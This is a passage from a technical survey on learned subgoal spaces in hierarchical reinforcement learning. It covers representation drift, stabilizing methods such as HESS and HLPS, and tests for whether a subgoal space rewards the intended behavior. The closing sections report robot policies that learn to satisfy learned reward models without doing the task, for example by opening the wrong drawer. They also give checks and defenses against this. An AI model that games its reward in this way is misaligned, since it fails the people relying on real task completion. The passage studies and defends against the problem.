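These tests used single-level policies whose goals came from the task, so they do not show how easily a manager could pick useful points in the space.

The inner product also did better here than a symmetric distance, averaging 42% against 38%. In LAVL, by contrast, replacing the distance with an inner product lowered success from 80% to 0% in the giant humanoid maze and from 87% to 26% on the task with drawers and locks. The two methods use these value functions differently. LAVL uses the same value function to train its policies, while Park and colleagues take only φ from theirs and train a separate, less restricted value function. LAVL's distance also uses two encoders instead of one.

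An earlier proposal compares goals by actions instead of values. In 2018, Ghosh, Gupta and Levine introduced actionable representations, which are learned from a trained goal-conditioned policy. Two goals are close together in the representation if the policy's action probabilities for them are similar on average across many states. The representation discards differences between goals that don't affect the agent's actions, but learning it requires a policy that can already reach the goals.

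### Encoders trained on a graph of visited states

G4RL, the add-on that improved HESS, uses a graph of visited states instead of a value function. The graph holds up to a fixed number of nodes, and the weight of a link increases by 1 each time the agent moves between the two nodes it connects. A state close to an existing node replaces it. Once the graph is full, any other new state replaces the oldest node.

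Zhang and colleagues train the encoder E to make E(u)·E(v) match the weight of the link between u and v, divided by the largest weight in the graph. With this inner product as a bonus, the worker's reward is

r = −‖φ(s′) − g‖² + α E(φ(s′))·E(g).

The manager still chooses g from the original subgoal space, so the encoder corrects that space without replacing it. When the observations are coordinates, the nodes also contain hand-picked features, such as positions and joint angles.

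The training target is 0 for any two states the agent never moves directly between, whether they are 3 steps apart or 300, so it gives little guidance for distant subgoals. The target also depends on how often the agent makes each move. If the agent crosses one doorway 100 times and another 5 times, their targets differ by a factor of 20 even if both crossings are equally easy.

The graph's links have no direction, and Zhang and colleagues designed the method for environments where most moves are reversible. It still improved results on Ant Push and an image version of Ant Fall, two tasks where a push can be permanent. Updating the graph every 5 or 10 steps removed much of the extra running time with little loss in success rate.

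### Subgoals inside a pretrained sequence model

A network trained only to predict actions may already represent subgoals. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models on recordings of agents that visited colored locations in a set order. The recordings, from a grid environment and one with the simulated ant, contained observations and actions but no rewards or subgoal labels.

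In the grid world, a linear classifier could predict the current subgoal from the model's internal activations. The researchers then used subgoal labels to train one linear controller per subgoal. Each controller uses a matrix U to change the activations e at a middle layer to e + Ue. Switching on the controllers in a new order made the model complete longer sequences of subgoals than it had seen in training.

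A second network, the metacontroller, learns to find such controllers without labels while the original model stays frozen. It produces a short code z, converts z into a matrix U, and decides when to replace z with a new code. Its training objective rewards accurate prediction of the recorded actions and penalizes codes that carry too much information. The metacontroller learned to switch codes when the subgoal changed, even though nothing in training marked those changes.

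For a new task, a manager learns by reinforcement learning which code to choose at each switch. The frozen model acts as the worker and needs no further reward, so the space has no distance function or test of arrival. Because a code is defined by the behavior it produces in the frozen model, the designer gets the behavior mapping Ψ directly instead of influencing it through a worker reward.

The new tasks gave a single reward for visiting a whole sequence of locations in the right order. Random sampling from the pretrained model succeeded about once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's actions failed. Kobayashi and colleagues report high success rates for the manager that chose codes, while all the alternatives they tested failed to learn within a million episodes. One allowed a new code at every step. Another trained the sequence model and the metacontroller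 together, and for most settings the metacontroller switched only once, at the start.

The second failure suggests that pretraining supplied the subgoals and that joint training let the model bypass them. But the tasks were built from a small set of subgoals that also appeared in the recordings, and the tests changed only their order, number and layout. A manager cannot elicit a behavior that the frozen model doesn't produce under any code, so this approach depends even more on the data than HIQL does. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that the setting was controlled and leave larger models and tasks to future work.

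## Keeping a learned subgoal space stable during training

An offline method can finish training φ before the manager chooses any subgoals. An agent that learns online must explore to collect data for training φ, so φ keeps changing while the manager and worker learn. This drift changes what a fixed subgoal vector means.

### A quarter turn

Suppose φ(s) = (x, y), in meters, and further training changes it to (y, −x). The stored subgoal (0, 1) used to mean "one meter north of the origin". It now means "one meter west of the origin", because the state that maps to it has x = −1 and y = 0. The table shows the distance reward for this subgoal before and after the change.

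| Where the ant ends up | Reward with the old φ | Reward with the new φ |
|---|---|---|
| One meter north | 0 | −1.41 |
| At the origin | −1 | −1 |
| One meter west | −1.41 | 0 |

A worker that still responds to (0, 1) by walking north now earns less than one that stands still.

A change in φ also makes the manager's past experience misleading. Its replay buffer may record that choosing (0, 1) at the origin led toward the target, but once the worker has adapted to the new φ, the same choice sends the worker west. HIRO relabels the manager's old subgoals to account for changes in the worker. Relabeling could also correct for drift in φ, but only after the worker has adapted. LESSON does not relabel subgoals, though Li and colleagues suggest adding this.

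Visit counts go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the agent stores visit counts by latent position and has been north 500 times but never east or west. After the turn, the 500 visits at (0, 1) count as visits to the west. An agent that looks for rarely visited places would then avoid the west, which it has never seen, and go north again.

The rotation doesn't change the distance between any two states. LESSON's loss depends only on these distances, so it doesn't penalize the rotation. Neither does the suboptimality loss if η rotates along with φ. Dwiel and colleagues found that rotated axes do no harm if they stay fixed. The harm occurs when the axes rotate after the policies and stored data have come to depend on them.

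Li and colleagues observed a similar change when they trained HESS, the successor to LESSON, without its stability penalty on Ant Maze with images. After 250,000 steps, a manager at the start of the maze had to pick a subgoal above the ant's current latent position, but by 650,000 steps it had to pick one to the right.

Drift also affects agents without a hierarchy. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) attributes it to training data and learning targets that keep changing as the agent learns. In a hierarchy, φ also defines the manager's actions and the worker's reward, so drift in φ changes both. Klissarov and colleagues write that understanding of such interacting changes remains limited, both in theory and in experiments.

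### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What stays consistent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze a pretrained φ | Rewards, subgoals and counts | Needs data from every place that matters |
| Update φ rarely | The same, but only between updates | New places wait longer for a useful embedding |
| Recompute stored rewards | The worker's rewards | Leaves the manager's records out of date |
| Give φ(s) to the worker | How the reward depends on the worker's input | The worker must relearn how its movements change φ |
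| Anchor φ to its earlier values | Roughly, the meaning of the anchored points | Slows the correction of mistakes |

Freezing the encoder is the simplest remedy when suitable data already exist. *TACTIC* (2026) trains a robot to move bodies and limbs using touch and vision, and embeds observations and subgoals with the same frozen encoders. For a rollover, the subgoals are two frames from the expert data in which the robot changes where it pulls. The reward's progress term uses labeled quantities such as head angle rather than latent distance, so freezing here mainly keeps the policy's inputs consistent.

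φ can be updated rarely without being trained less. HESS updates φ every 100 episodes, using 50,000 batches each time. With 500-step episodes, that averages one batch per step, the same as in LESSON, but φ stays fixed for 50,000 steps at a time. LESSON makes a small change to φ at every step and updates the worker equally often so the worker can keep up.

Recomputing rewards takes little compute because the buffer already contains the states. The program evaluates −‖φ(s′) − g‖ with the current φ whenever it samples a step. LESSON's published algorithm computes the reward when the agent collects the step, and its buffer holds up to a million steps, so an implementation that follows it could train the worker on rewards computed with a much older φ.

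Recomputed rewards are correct for the new meaning of g, which is all the worker needs. The manager's records are harder to repair because they describe what happened when the worker pursued the old meaning of g. One solution, similar to HAC's relabeling, is to store the state the worker reached and use its current embedding as the subgoal, encoding the state again after every change in φ.

Giving φ(s) to the worker has a narrower effect. In HESS, the worker receives both s and φ(s), so its reward, the distance between φ(s) and g, is always the same function of its inputs. But after the quarter turn, walking north changes the first latent coordinate instead of the second, and the worker has to relearn how its actions change φ(s).

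### HESS: holding the embeddings that already fit

HESS, which Li and colleagues first posted in 2021 and published in 2022, anchors only some of the states. Before each update, the program ranks stored triplets by LESSON's loss. It then adds a penalty for moving the first state of each triplet in the best-fitting 30%:

L_s = E[λ(s) ‖φ(s) − φ_old(s)‖].

Here φ_old is the representation before the update, and λ(s) is 0.1 for the selected states and 0 for all others. Changing the representation of states that already satisfy the loss would do little to reduce it, while φ can still adjust to newly discovered places.

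The penalty discourages the quarter turn, which would move a state 5 units from the origin by 5√2 ≈ 7.1 units and add about 0.7 to the loss if that state is anchored. But the anchor moves along with φ, so the space could still make a quarter turn over 90 updates of one degree, each adding less than 0.01 to the loss for the same state. The penalty therefore slows rotation but doesn't permanently fix the orientation.

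Li and colleagues combine the penalty with prioritized sampling, which trains φ more often on triplets with a high loss. Because all states share one network, this could also change the representations of states it already fits well, but the penalty limits these changes.

A weight that falls gradually with the loss, 0.1/√(1 + loss), performed slightly worse. When the margin is 1, a constant φ gives every triplet a loss of 1, but those triplets would still get 71% of the full weight, so this version barely distinguishes good embeddings from bad ones.

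### Why HESS does not rely on visit counts alone

HESS explores by choosing subgoals with low visit counts. It divides the two-dimensional latent space into cells and counts the visits to each cell, as well as to the places the agent usually reaches afterward.

In Ant Maze, Li and colleagues compared visit counts by x, y position with counts by latent position after 200,000 steps, and the two did not match. Between 150,000 and 200,000 steps, changes in φ had moved the embeddings of familiar states to new parts of the latent space, where the counts were low. They also found that counts at the edge of the explored latent area did not rise with further exploration, because φ kept changing.

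HESS addresses this with a second score, called potential. It takes a candidate subgoal, extends it 5 units farther in the same direction, and checks how close the worker has come to such extended targets in the past. A place that looks new only because φ changed, or that lies against a wall, should score poorly. Without this score, the chosen subgoals clustered near corners, where counts were low but the agent could go no farther, and success rates were much lower.

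Potential reduces the harm from errors in the counts but does not correct them. A designer could also re-encode the buffer after each update and rebuild the counts. HESS's buffer holds up to a million steps, so this would take up to a million extra network evaluations every 50,000 steps.

### How much the stability penalty helps

HESS's advantage over LESSON on tasks with sparse rewards is weak evidence about the effect of stability, because HESS also explores differently. Li and colleagues therefore removed the penalty, and then removed prioritized sampling as well. Both removals made a larger difference with image observations than with coordinates. They attribute this to φ generalizing well from coordinates, while images are harder to represent. With the penalty, embeddings near the start of the image maze hardly moved after 250,000 steps.

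The settings that control stability also work well only within a certain range. Updating φ every 50 to 150 episodes worked, although 50 slightly hurt performance. With updates every 500 episodes, φ learned so slowly that the agent could hardly learn Ant Maze with images. Anchoring too large a share of the states also reduced performance.

*Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Latent Landmark Graphs* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reused the penalty in a method called HILL and found a similar trade-off. Anchoring too many states interfered with learning φ, while anchoring too few weakened the penalty's effect. HILL draws its candidate subgoals from stored states and re-encodes them each time it builds a graph of landmarks, which keeps them up to date, but its visit counts still accumulate in the changing latent space.

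In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Ant Push, LESSON at first improved about as fast as HILL, but its success rate later fell. They attribute the fall to LESSON's unstable representation. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test LESSON with a stabilized φ.

### A probabilistic representation

HLPS, introduced in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), smooths the embeddings instead of penalizing changes to them. An encoder network turns each state into a vector f(s). A Gaussian-process layer then treats f(s) as a noisy reading of the true embedding φ(s), which it estimates from the readings of several states together.

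A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel sets how closely the function's values at two states should agree. HLPS uses

κ(s, s′) = a²(1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ),

where d is the distance between the two states, a sets the size of the values, and ℓ sets how far apart two states can be and still influence each other. If the rows of F are the encoder's outputs and C contains the kernel values for all pairs of states, the estimated embeddings are

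Z = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹F,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Training learns a, ℓ and σ.

For example, suppose a = 1, σ² = 0.2, and the encoder gives two states the values 1 and 2. If the states are 0.5ℓ apart, the kernel value is 0.78 and the estimates are 1.09 and 1.61, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.52. If they are 3ℓ apart, the gap shrinks only to 0.83. An erratic encoder output therefore has less effect when the outputs for similar states differ from it.

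HLPS uses the mean estimate as the subgoal point, and the worker's reward is the negative distance to it. The uncertainty determines how far each new encoder output moves the embedding while the agent acts, but neither the reward nor the manager's choice of subgoals uses it directly. HLPS predicts the next embedding from the previous one and then corrects it, as a Kalman filter does. In simplified form, the correction is the difference between the encoder's output and the prediction, multiplied by v/(v + σ²), where v is the variance of the prediction. With σ² = 0.2, the correction is 20% of the difference if v = 0.05 and 80% if v = 0.8. Larger changes in the state make the prediction less certain, which gives the encoder's output more weight.

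This procedure needs the same amount of computation at every step, whereas solving for all states at once needs much more as the trajectory grows. But it makes the embedding depend on the states the agent has just passed through. Two visits to the same state can give slightly different embeddings, so a subgoal's preimage is no longer an exact set of states, even if the network stops changing.

The HLPS loss also depends only on distances, and the Gaussian-process layer treats all latent directions alike, so neither prevents the latent space from rotating by a quarter turn. The evidence that HLPS is stable is therefore experimental. On a noisy version of Ant Fall, its latent space did not change significantly after the first 5 million of 10 million steps, while the spaces learned by HESS and LESSON kept shifting.

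### Results with random disturbances

The researchers made the environments stochastic by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the ant's x, y position at every step. The table shows success rates with sparse rewards after 10 million steps, averaged over 10 runs.

| Task | HLPS | HESS | LESSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze | 93% | 84% | 77% |
| Ant Maze, images | 79% | 67% | 71% |
| Ant Push | 91% | 77% | 71% |
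| Ant Push, images | 87% | 73% | 67% |
| Ant Fall | 79% | 29% | 54% |
| Ant Fall, images | 74% | 30% | 32% |
| Four rooms | 89% | 82% | 77% |
| Four rooms, images | 57% | 42% | 21% |

HESS did worse than LESSON on Ant Fall, despite its stability penalty. The paper's explanation is that counts from a changing subgoal space misdirected its exploration, especially because start and target positions varied during training. HESS was designed for a fixed start and target.

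HLPS lost less performance than the other two methods as the noise increased. It also performed best without noise, so noise tolerance explains only part of its advantage. In an ablation, a version with the probabilistic layer and a loss similar to LESSON's performed almost as well as full HLPS and much better than a version with neither the layer nor the new loss. This suggests that the layer matters more than the new loss.

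The tests without noise also complicate the case for stability. They included a hierarchy with x, y subgoals, a space that cannot drift. After 5 million steps, this hierarchy succeeded 64% of the time on Ant Maze, compared with 96% for HLPS and 89% for LESSON. It also trailed all three learned spaces on Ant Push and Ant Fall. Drift therefore cannot be the main limit on these systems, unless something unrelated held back the x, y version.

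### S3 stabilizes the manager's choices

A method can be called stable without stabilizing φ. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) addresses the problem that the manager cannot rely on a worker whose abilities are still changing. Its subgoals are offsets in the raw state space, so it has no learned φ that could drift.

S3 trains a network to predict the distribution of states the worker may reach c steps after receiving a subgoal. The manager's extra reward favors subgoals for which this distribution has low total variance. For example, if pushing a block has two equally likely results 4 units apart, the gap between them contributes a variance of 4, even if there is no spread around either result. The extra reward therefore favors a safer approach to the block.

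After 5 million steps, S3 succeeded on 37% of Ant Fall attempts, compared with 6% for HIRO and 0% for HRAC, which limits subgoals to nearby states. On Ant Push, S3 reached 19% and HRAC 18%, a difference far smaller than the variation between the five runs. S3 and HRAC were also about equal on Ant Maze.

Adding this reward to a system with a learned φ would not remove drift. If the predictor was trained on old embeddings, a change in φ could look like unpredictable behavior by the worker. Shrinking the latent space would also lower the variance without making the worker more reliable.

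### Measuring drift

A designer can measure drift by encoding a fixed batch of states before and after an update and comparing the results. Measuring slowness instead compares the encodings of successive states under the same φ.

The average movement of the embeddings is a useful first measure, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. *Alignment and stability of embeddings* (2021) points out that a rotation and a shift can produce the same overall score, so it measures them separately. The table gives an example with four states at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

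| Change in φ | Average movement | Shift of the center | Best-fitting rotation | Average movement left after undoing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 1.41 | 0 | 90° | 0 |
| Shift by 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0° | 0 |
| Stretch to 2.41 times the size | 1.41 | 0 | 0° | 1.41 |

Shifting the learned space during training changes the meaning of absolute subgoals but not of displacements, while rotating it changes both. Stretching the space makes a fixed success threshold stricter. All three can leave old visit counts assigned to the wrong cells.

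Orthogonal Procrustes, a standard calculation, finds the best-fitting rotation. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains that the resulting similarity score is designed to be unaffected by rotations. The same is true of centered kernel alignment (CKA), another common score, according to *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024). The two versions of φ in the quarter-turn example would count as identical under both scores, so a designer should record the rotation angle as well as the score.

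Plots of a learned subgoal space can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues used t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane, to plot the subgoal embeddings that G4RL learned in an ant maze. The embeddings formed a few isolated chains after 2,000 episodes and were spread more evenly by 6,000, which shows that the space was still reorganizing. But t-SNE computes a new layout for each plot, so we can't infer from a rotation between two plots whether φ itself rotated.

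If the states' physical positions are known, a designer can also measure drift in meters. For each of several stored subgoals, the designer finds the state in the batch whose embedding is closest to the subgoal under the old φ, does the same under the new φ, and measures the distance between the two states. In the quarter-turn example, the subgoal (0, 1) moves from one meter north to one meter west, a distance of 1.41 meters. Drift matters most for data that stay in use for a long time, such as the steps in HESS's buffer, which can be 20 updates old.

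### When stability preserves a bad space

A φ that maps every state to the same point never drifts, so low drift is useful only if the space is also good. Early in training, the space often isn't good yet, which is why freezing φ early hurt LESSON's performance.

Anchoring can cause a milder version of the same problem. HESS always anchors the best-fitting 30% of triplets, even if all of them fit badly. An absolute limit on the loss would avoid this, since no state would be anchored until its embedding was good enough.

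A low loss can also hide a bad subgoal space. If φ encoded elapsed time early in training, LESSON's loss would be low, and the penalty would make this mistake harder to correct. The designer should therefore check what φ encodes before strengthening the anchor, and again when the agent reaches a new part of the environment. If the space is bad, it is better to retrain φ without the anchor, re-encode the stored states, and discard any of the manager's records that cannot be converted.

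## Testing whether the chosen space rewards the intended behavior

A stable subgoal space can still reward the wrong behavior. Four tests can reveal this, and it makes sense to start with those that need the least training. Searching for collisions and perturbing coordinates require only an encoder and some states, so a designer can do both before training a policy. Scoring arrivals requires a trained worker, and comparing φ with an oracle space requires a second training run.

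Most of the measurements from 2026 come from agents without a hierarchy. Some are planners that search for actions leading close to a goal image, and others are single policies trained on a learned reward. Their goal measures serve the same purpose as a worker's reward, but these agents have no manager that could learn to work around errors in the measure.

### Test 1: search for collisions

A collision is a pair of states that are close in φ but lead to very different outcomes. To find collisions, the designer encodes a large sample of states, lists each state's nearest neighbors in φ, and computes how much their outcomes differ, giving more weight to the worst pairs than to the average. The difference can be the number of steps from one state to the other, or the gap between the returns that a trained policy earns from each. A collision is a bad result when the two states lie within the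 worker's usual arrival error of each other.

When the subgoals in Ant Push are x, y positions, this search should flag that the ant can reach (0, 8) in two ways, only one of which leaves the path to the target open. The search has to use the simulator's full state because the observation omits the block.

If the environment is small, the designer can check every position. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) places a ball at each legal point of a maze, renders the image and measures the latent distance between its encoding and that of a goal image. This distance was often informative near the goal, but farther away it could be misleadingly low for a similar-looking position on the other side of a wall.

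A space can also rank the steps toward a goal wrongly. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues tested this in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) by treating a later frame of a recorded trajectory as the goal. They counted how often the frame five steps ahead was closer to the goal in latent distance than the frame five steps behind. Guessing would give 50%. In a point-mass maze, the score was 98% for goals 15 steps away, 66% at 30 steps and 32% at 50 steps.

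A designer should run this check at the distances where the manager sets subgoals, since a space like this one might work with c = 10 but not with c = 50. Nearby targets helped the planner, whose success rate for goals 200 steps away rose from 12% to 85% when it aimed at points about 30 steps ahead on a route through recorded data.

### Test 2: perturb one coordinate at a time

For each coordinate i, the designer changes the state by an amount δᵢ, holds everything else fixed and measures how far φ moves:

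wᵢ = ‖φ(s with coordinate i changed by δᵢ) − φ(s)‖.

If δᵢ is the smallest change that matters to the task, the values of wᵢ can be compared across coordinates. The result is bad if wᵢ is small for something the subgoal should control, or large for something the worker should be free to vary or cannot affect, such as a clock.

Nachum and colleagues (2019) ran a version of this test on Ant Block Maze. They took an episode from a successful policy and, at four time steps, changed either the ant's x, y position or the block's. The learned φ responded much more to the block's position, which suits a task whose reward depends mainly on where the block is, although early in the episode it responded to a mix of the two. The evidence comes from a hierarchical policy with a manager and worker, but it is a plot of a single trajectory.

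Sakib and colleagues quantified a similar comparison for a planner without a hierarchy. In simulated robot-arm tasks, they positioned the hand and the object independently. They divided the latent change from moving the hand 5 cm by the latent change from leaving the object off target by its success tolerance. Across nine tasks that involved objects, the ratio ranged from 2.6 to 14, so correcting a small hand error reduced the latent distance more than finishing the task did. With raw pixels, the ratio ranged from 6.3 to 35.

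A planner that minimized this latent distance solved none of 72 object episodes, even though it used the true simulator to predict outcomes. The latent features contained the object's position, since a linear readout of them located the object to within the success tolerance, but the distance gave that position too little weight.

A representation can also store a coordinate too coarsely. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, used linear regression to read a robot hand's position from another planner's latent state. On a cube-stacking task, the median error was 3.2 cm, but success required the hand to be within 2 cm of its goal. Adding the hand's position as a training target cut the error to 0.14 cm but did not raise the success rate. With both the hand and the cube as targets, the success rate rose from 30% to 35%. They trained only one model per condition, so the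 size of the gain is uncertain.

Testing one coordinate at a time can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose φ is the block's position minus the ant's. It responds to a change in either one, but if the ant pushes the block 3 units, both positions change by the same amount and φ doesn't change. The designer should therefore also test changes that occur together in practice. Physically possible states are safer test cases than edited observations, because editing can put the ant inside a wall, where φ's output may be meaningless.

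Changing the distance function doesn't always fix a poor weighting. In 2021, *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* argued that measuring distance by a learned estimate of time steps would put more weight on objects, since a robot can change its own pose quickly. But a 2026 temporal distance that Sakib and colleagues tested still depended mostly on the arm's travel time, and using it solved none of the six object tasks either.

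The planner had more success with a closer target. When it used the original distance and aimed at the frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration of the same episode, it solved 65 of the 72 episodes. Matching the recorded arm movements also moved the object. This success rate is an upper bound, because a deployed agent would not have that demonstration.

### Test 3: score each arrival by φ and by the full state

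A latent vector from the manager doesn't specify a full target state, so the designer needs a recorded state as the target. The designer encodes that state with φ, gives the result to the worker as a subgoal, and checks the state the worker reaches in two ways. It counts as a latent hit if its encoding is within ε of the subgoal, and as a true hit if every coordinate that matters is within its own tolerance of the recorded state. A latent success rate well above the true one means that the worker is often rewarded without reaching the intended state.

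The success rate should exclude episodes that already meet the goal at the start. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) found that 73.2% of episodes in a cube-moving task did so. The planner succeeded in 70.0% of all episodes but in only 38.8% of those that did not start at the goal.

The table below uses invented data for a gripper carrying a cup. A true hit requires the gripper to be within 3 cm of its target and the cup to be upright.

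| Gripper within 3 cm? | Cup upright? | Invented arrivals | Latent hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60 | 58 |
| Yes | No | 34 | 34 |
| No | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| No | No | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **95** |

Latent success is 95%, but true success is 60%. Of the 95 attempts that pass the latent test, 37 fail the true one, and in 34 of those the gripper is in the right place but the cup is tipped. When the gripper is in place, the latent test accepts 58 of 60 upright cups and all 34 tipped ones. The worker controls position well, but the space barely encodes the cup's angle.

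Before changing φ, the designer should compare the latent errors for upright and tipped cups. If tipped cups have larger errors, a smaller ε may separate them. If both groups have a median error of 0.08, for example, a smaller ε would reject both equally, so φ needs to represent the angle or give it more weight. The designer should also check whether the cups were already tipped when the attempts began. If the gripper cannot set a cup upright, the worker could not have reached the subgoals in those attempts.

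When scores on both measures are low, the worker may not be skilled enough, or its reward may give too little guidance, but it is not collecting reward for false arrivals.

### Test 4: swap in an oracle space

To measure how much return the agent loses by using the chosen space, the designer trains the hierarchy again with φ replaced by coordinates known to suit the task, as Nachum and colleagues did with x and y. The algorithm, the networks, c and the number of training steps stay the same. The designer also has to convert the subgoal ranges and any tolerance to the new units.

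A much higher task return with the oracle is a bad result for the chosen space. If both versions fail, the cause probably lies elsewhere, such as in exploration or the worker's training. The oracle should contain no unnecessary coordinates, since a single constant coordinate stopped Dwiel and colleagues' two-level agent from converging.

Detecting a small difference in success rate between two subgoal spaces requires many runs. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 10 runs per space give a standard error of about 9 points for the difference in means. A difference of 10 points could then easily be due to chance.

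An oracle may also not be the best possible space. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared three versions of a planner without a hierarchy that differed only in their goal measure. The version whose measure best predicted physical distance, with a score of 0.99, reached 88% success, while another with a score of 0.82 reached 98%. A learned φ may therefore outperform x and y, and a small gap shows only that φ does about as well as this oracle.

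### Agents that satisfied a learned goal without doing the task

Training can make false arrivals more common because they earn reward. The measured cases below all come from agents without a hierarchy, whose rewards score images or videos against an instruction or examples of success rather than a latent subgoal.

In 2019, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* described policies that cause a success classifier to report false successes by reaching states unlike its training examples. Its method counters this by having a person label a modest number of the states that the policy reaches.

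Larger models still make such mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot told to put a toy monkey on a towel. The robot only held the toy above the towel, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, scored the attempt 5 out of 5.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) measured what happens when a policy trains on a reward of this kind. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots against an instruction. The table shows how the rates changed during training, in percentage points.

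| Reward used in training | Middle drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A designer who tracked only task success would have seen an improvement with Robometer. The reward model also looked accurate overall, because most failed attempts made little progress and received low scores.

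Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for a policy that maximizes reward minus β times its KL divergence from the initial policy. If p(c) is the probability of outcome c, then for large β,

d log p(c) / d(1/β) ≈ E[r | c] − E[r].

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all the attempts it can replace. Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Both outcomes scored far above average, so the formula predicts that both will become more common at similar relative rates.

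A designer can use the same rule to check a proposed reward before training. They run the initial policy, label its outcomes, score them with the reward, and compare the average score for each kind of failure with the average for the attempts it competes with. The check predicted correctly in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

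They did not test it on a manager and worker, but the same reasoning should apply. Early in training, the worker usually ends up far from the subgoal, so a false hit earns much more reward than average and should become more common.

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by returning objects that the instruction did not name to their starting positions in the simulator, rendering the images again and scoring those. This removed the reward for moving the wrong drawer. On a physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original Robometer reward. Removing all reward whenever another object moved did not work on this task, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

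Another defense is to train the reward model on failures. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch using only a model's estimates of progress as the reward. They reviewed failed attempts by hand and blamed false reports of success for 42% of the failures with GPT-5 as the reward model and 9% of those with their own model, SOLE-R1. Failures with SOLE-R1 more often occurred because it missed brief events, such as first contact, and gave the robot too little reward to learn from. Removing real failed attempts from SOLE-R1's training data made it easier to exploit.

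Failure data alone may not be enough. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained its model on failed attempts and on videos paired with the wrong instruction, but the model still rewarded opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the right action on the wrong object in the same scene. For a subgoal space, the equivalent would be pairs such as an upright cup and a tipped cup in the same place.

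### What these tests can miss

The tests cover only states that a policy has visited or that the designer thought to construct. If a worker makes 300 independent arrivals with no false hits, its false-hit rate is probably below 1%. But further training changes which states the worker reaches, so this limit may not hold for a later version.

As a worker improves, it can also find new states that map to the same subgoal. A clumsy gripper may keep a cup upright because it drops the cup whenever it tilts it. Once it can tilt the cup without dropping it, it may learn to do so because the cup reaches the same position faster. Luo and colleagues' check has the same limit because it relies on the initial policy's attempts, which may not include behavior that appears during training.

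The designer should therefore repeat the arrival test with fresh attempts throughout training, especially after a sudden rise in latent success. It may also help to train a spare worker on the latent reward alone, start it in unusual states and inspect where it ends up. Neither measure can rule out false arrivals in a large state space. Similarly, according to the 2019 paper on robot learning, only negative examples covering the entire state space would fully prevent exploitation of a success classifier.
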